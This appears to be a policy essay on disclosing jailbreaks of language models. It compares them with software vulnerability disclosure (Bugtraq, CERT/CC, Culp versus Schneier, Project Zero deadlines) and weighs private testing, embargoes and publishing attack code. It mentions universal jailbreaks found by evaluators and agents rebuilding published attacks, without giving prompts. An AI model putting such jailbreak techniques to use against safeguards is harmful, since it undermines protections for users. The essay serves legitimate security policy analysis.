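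The weakness of the CNAS plan is that the government was a party to the Fable dispute. A process run by two agencies would produce better evidence, but officials would control its release, and critics who doubted the administration's motives in June would also doubt its test results. An independent clearinghouse funded by the companies would raise similar doubts about the companies' motives. Either could reduce these doubts by letting a second body with different loyalties examine the evidence.

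On June 30, Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. These promises strengthen government testing but don't give anyone outside the government more to check. The White House launched a clearinghouse in July, but as Luta Security describes it, that body coordinates finding and fixing software flaws, not model jailbreaks.

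### How private sharing meets the four needs

Private testing produces strong attacks. UK AISI reports that it has found jailbreaks in every model it has tested, and according to CNAS, AISI found a universal one for GPT-5.5 in under six hours. AISI's testers have repeatedly found failures before the public did. However, only the trusted evaluators get these attacks. That group usually excludes university researchers, whose defenses often broke in the outside re-tests, and small companies that build on an open-weight classifier. They can read about the February attack but can't run it on their own systems, so private sharing among large developers does almost nothing to test their claims.

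**Verifiability.** Readers have to trust the evaluator, and the published accounts can leave even a trusting reader unsure. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to CNAS, the model's system card reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few tasks to count as universal, but readers can't see how many it worked on. Trust is easiest to justify when the evaluator is named, can publish without permission and has reported failures before. UK AISI has a good record of being named and of reporting failures. The public learned of CAISI's findings on Fable 5 through the model's developer.

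When an evaluator tests under a separate agreement with each company, the scores are harder to compare than those from a single benchmark such as MLCommons's. In February, UK AISI used slightly different questions for Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's, so even its own two scores can't be used to rank them. CNAS's proposal to run each new jailbreak against models from several companies would help more than another round of separate tests.

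Private arrangements are weakest on reproducibility. People outside UK AISI and the two companies have only an incomplete description of the February attack. Bounty findings under permanent nondisclosure may never become available to anyone else. Fable 5 has also had different safeguards since July 1, so even if Amazon published its report, outsiders could check its claims about the June system only if Anthropic had kept a copy and let them use it.

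## The full-disclosure dispute in software security

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have argued about private reporting since the late 1980s. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, while in coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed delay. Finders adopted both practices because vendors had often failed to act on private reports.

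### Private reports and the Bugtraq list

The Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC, opened in 1988 and became a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Its staff verified each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. This policy let a vendor keep a flaw secret by not fixing it (Schneier, 2001). Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had co-founded a security company, writes that many flaws stayed open for years and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

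In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a software flaw. It had no moderator at first. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* contrasts Bugtraq with CERT, whose staff processed each report, sometimes removed information and issued a vague advisory. A University of Florida mathematician praised Bugtraq's first archived post for giving him what he needed "without a bunch of legal noise".

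Chasin (1994), in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, reminded the list's 2,000 members that it was for discussing Unix security holes in detail, including how to exploit and fix them, and not for breaking into systems. Members included system administrators and vendors' staff, but also people who wrote and used attack programs, so a post that helped one group could help the other.

Vendors found published attack code hard to dismiss, though some tried. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT. Goerzen and Coleman report that most of the security community agreed the tool exploited a flaw, but Microsoft denied that there was one. After several more years of public attacks on its products, Microsoft declared security its highest priority in 2002 and began hiring its critics. Goerzen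 and Coleman attribute this change to the public pressure, though their account rests partly on interviews with the hackers who applied it.

CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would stop waiting for vendors and publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for especially serious or difficult cases. It argued that researchers who had no responsible outlet often felt forced to publish on their own to make vendors act. However, it refused to distribute exploits (working attack programs), because in its experience they helped far fewer people than they harmed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days.

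### Culp's essay and Schneier's reply

The best-known argument against publishing came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, on the publication of step-by-step attack instructions. The worms had done billions of dollars of damage within a year. His evidence was that they used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code.

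Culp also denied that published exploits help defenders. He argued that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said publishing exploits did not make people install patches either, since some patches had been available for up to a year when the worms struck. He wanted anyone who found a flaw to work privately with the vendor and then publish only which products the flaw affected, how much damage it could do and how to guard against it.

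The copied code is good evidence that publication made the worms easier to write, but it doesn't show that nobody would have written them without it. The unused patches show that publication had failed to get users to act. But they also weaken Culp's case in one respect, because vendors had fixed the flaws, which is what supporters of full disclosure mainly wanted vendors to do.

Schneier replied a month later with a way to compare the two policies. He pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time, rising as more people learn of the flaw, jumping when someone writes an easy tool, and falling after a patch, though never to zero. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure" and argued that a good policy makes it as small as possible. If danger is roughly constant until the fix, the area is

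exposure = danger per day × days until the fix.

To use invented numbers, suppose a secret flaw causes one unit of danger a day and the vendor takes 300 days to fix it, for a total of 300 units. Publishing the flaw raises the danger to five units a day but embarrasses the vendor into fixing it in 30 days, for a total of 150. Publication reduces the total only because the fix comes sooner. If the vendor still took 300 days, the total would be 1,500.

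Schneier thought vendors would not fix flaws faster unless researchers published detailed evidence, including code. A vendor could deny that a flaw was real if the warning was vague, or call it theoretical if the researcher published scientific details without code. He also argued that outsiders need demonstration code to check whether a patch works.

But he agreed with Culp that it is irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute exploits that anyone can use easily. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that their operators cannot easily fix. He admitted the line is hard to draw, because many programs are useful to both attackers and defenders, and the difference is sometimes "merely marketing".

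### Fixed deadlines as a compromise

In 2001 Schneier already wanted researchers to tell the vendor that they would publish in a few weeks, and then to do so. Schneier (2007) explained in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* why such warnings work. A flaw mostly hurts a company's customers, not the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. The threat of publication is almost as effective as publication, but only as long as researchers can carry it out.

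The security specialist Marcus Ranum opposed Schneier in a companion essay, *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, complaining that consultants were announcing holes in commercial products as marketing. Schneier had already conceded the point about motives in 2001, but argued that a researcher's wish for publicity does not make the information wrong.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the schedule, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws went unfixed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. It later added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a fix, and in 2021 an extra 30 days for users to install it.

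Project Zero also discloses that a flaw exists without describing it. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Outsiders can see how long a vendor has had the report, and attackers learn little.

Language models have since called the 90-day deadline into question. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish at 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and that it would cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons. Attackers can now find the same flaws sooner and turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch protects few people. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once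 found a few a year, and it cannot negotiate over each one.

Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted vendors, who warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they had not yet fixed and could push them to fix Project Zero's findings before more severe flaws. A deadline speeds up a fix only if someone has time to write it, and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that software maintainers might "burn out and give up".

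### Project Zero's figures

Project Zero has published the share of its reports that vendors fixed in time. The second and third counts below overlap, and all three use slightly different rules.

| Reports counted | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the grace period | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 fixed flaws, up to February 2015 | 85% | Not given | Not given |
| 346 fixed flaws, reported 2019 to 2021 | 85% | 10% | 5% fixed later |
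| 1,927 flaws, February 2015 to July 2025 | 85% | 12% | 3% published without a patch |

The first count comes from Google (2015), the second from Schoen (2022) and the third from Google Project Zero (2019), a page the team updated in 2025. Vendors can meet a 90-day limit most of the time. How often they did so barely changed in a decade, which suggests that vendors adjusted to the deadline early or that many of them would have met it anyway. The counts don't show which explanation is right, since Project Zero has no comparable group of flaws reported without a deadline.

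The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Schoen lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux separately and groups about 40 smaller vendors and projects as "others", whose average fell from 63 days to 29. If the mix of vendors is held at its 2019 level, "others" accounts for roughly two thirds of the overall improvement, and the combined average for the four large vendors fell only from about 68 days to 62. Schoen warns that the improvement in "others" may reflect a change in what Project Zero's researchers chose to examine.

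Schoen adds that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as special because the team is known to be reliable and to publish. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how quickly vendors fix flaws reported by others, but special treatment would fit Schneier's argument that a credible threat gets attention. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's responses to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years. Keeping the product constant makes this a better comparison, but it covers only one vendor, and the team does not rule out other causes.

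### What published exploit code does to attacks

CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about the harm from publishing exploit code, and neither gives numbers. CERT/CC refuses to distribute exploits, based on its experience. Project Zero publishes demonstration code and says it sees no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws it published before a patch and flaws it published after one. It explains that a modern attack usually needs several flaws in sequence, while its code generally exploits only one. It adds that anyone able to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another way to carry it out.

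React2Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used set of tools for building websites, supports the case against publishing attack code. In December 2025 somebody published demonstration code for it, and within hours attackers had used the code against more than 50 organizations, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7, who wrote the column, cites no source for the figure and does not estimate how many of the attackers could have written their own code. Still, the speed of the attacks makes it hard to believe that published code is harmless.

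McKee nevertheless favors publishing. He argues that well-funded attackers will write an exploit anyway, and that defenders need one to test whether their tools detect it. Security companies can also feed the code to a language model and get detection rules within seconds. He accepts that published code helps unskilled attackers, but thinks defenders lose more when only skilled attackers have the code.

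Withholding code may no longer delay unskilled attackers for long. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand describes downloading the changes that several security patches had made to React, the software that React2Shell affected. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in half an hour, which used to take experienced people days. The same seems to be happening with jailbreaks, since agents rebuilt published attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

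Private sharing has failed quickly too. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag and agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. In a milder case, Anand reported a flaw in an online store and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks.

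### Where jailbreaks resemble software flaws

Developers of language models now grade reports about their own products, as software vendors did in the 1990s, and outsiders often have to trust someone's account. In an example Schneier gave in 2001, the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical, and customers could only choose whether to trust Ferguson or Intel. Users of Claude Fable 5 faced a similar choice in June 2026, between trusting Anthropic and trusting the government.

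Schneier's point about checking repairs also applies to jailbreak defenses. Google Project Zero recalls several patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Carlini likewise broke the image defense Sabre again after its designers revised it. When a developer says that it has blocked a jailbreak, a person with the attack program can look for another one instead of only confirming that the old prompt fails.

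From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws that its models find in their software and 45 days to fix others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Its reason is that other models will probably find the same flaws. Yet researchers in its bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks must stay silent indefinitely unless it consents. A weapons jailbreak could do more harm than most software flaws, which is a reason to keep the prompt secret, but the argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks. OpenAI is more consistent, since its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timetable open by default for flaws the company finds in other people's software.

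Under such agreements, the bounty hunter gives up the threat of publication, which in Schneier's account made vendors cooperate. Private testing arrangements for language models resemble coordinated disclosure, except that most set no date after which the finder may publish.

### Flaws that no patch closes

Full disclosure helps only if publication leads to an earlier fix. In the invented example, publishing a flaw multiplied the exposure by five when the vendor did not fix it any sooner. Publication may not speed up the fix for many jailbreaks, and UK AISI's attack on safeguard classifiers seems to be one of them. Schneier's own objection to publishing flaws that operators cannot easily fix seems to apply to releasing a working program for that attack.

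Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, noting that some methods let a defender block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a private report with a short deadline should work about as well as it does for software. The worms Culp described in 2001 spread because users had not installed Microsoft's patches. A company that runs its own model can do better than Microsoft could, since it can change the model for everyone at once. Attackers also can't learn what the company fixed by comparing the old and new versions of a private system, as Anand did with React.

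Developers of open-weight models cannot force anyone to install a fix, and people who want the jailbreak to work will keep the old version.

Project Zero's defense of demonstration code is also less convincing for jailbreaks. Its code is usually one part of a longer attack that somebody else would have to finish, whereas a jailbreak prompt is often the whole attack, since the user types it and reads the answer. Attack programs fall somewhere between the two because running them takes computing power and some skill, though better programs require less skill.

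### One attack, many models

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one vendor is responsible for the flaw. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has to tell all of them and hope that none reveals it before the slowest has a fix. Software security faced the same problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline for them to 216 days, one of only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases.

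Project Zero generally declines to share its reports with third parties, even organizations that the flaw affects. It has seen private sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, and people never agree on who should be included. CERT/CC instead coordinates fixes among all the affected vendors. Its method is better suited to jailbreaks that work on many models, but telling more people makes a leak more likely, and the Dirty Frag episode shows that even a group that keeps the secret may have only hours to respond.

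Jailbreaks are probably easy to rediscover, too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report universal jailbreaks that came from combining simple public techniques, so another patient person could presumably find some of the same ones. An embargo on such a jailbreak delays attackers less than an embargo on an attack as hard to reproduce as UK AISI's.

### Code for testing the next defense

The software dispute was mostly about making a vendor repair a particular product. Once the vendor has released a patch and users have installed it, the exploit has little further use. People who want jailbreak attack code made public want to run it against defenses that do not exist yet, so a deadline for repairing today's model does not give them what they need. For the same reason, Project Zero's record of timely patches is not evidence on whether public code makes testing more honest.

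Testing tools are a closer comparison to public jailbreak code than exploits are. Schneier recalls that Dan Farmer was vilified for writing SATAN, a program that looked for weaknesses in other people's computers, and that by 2001 companies were selling similar programs to administrators. L0phtCrack, a hackers' tool for breaking weak passwords, became a commercial product for finding them. Defenders came to use both kinds of program routinely, even though attackers could use them too.

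Culp approved of testing tools that do no damage and that only a system's legitimate administrator can run, and he advised against building any tool that could not be limited in this way. A developer can follow that advice by letting outsiders run attack programs on its model remotely, but nobody can follow it for a program that attacks open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model is its administrator.

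Publishing attack code immediately is easiest to justify when the defense is academic and nobody has deployed it. Breaking such a defense endangers no users, so the usual reason for an embargo, giving designers time to protect them, does not apply. The remaining risk is that the code also works on systems people do use, which depends on how much it had to be tailored to the defense it broke.
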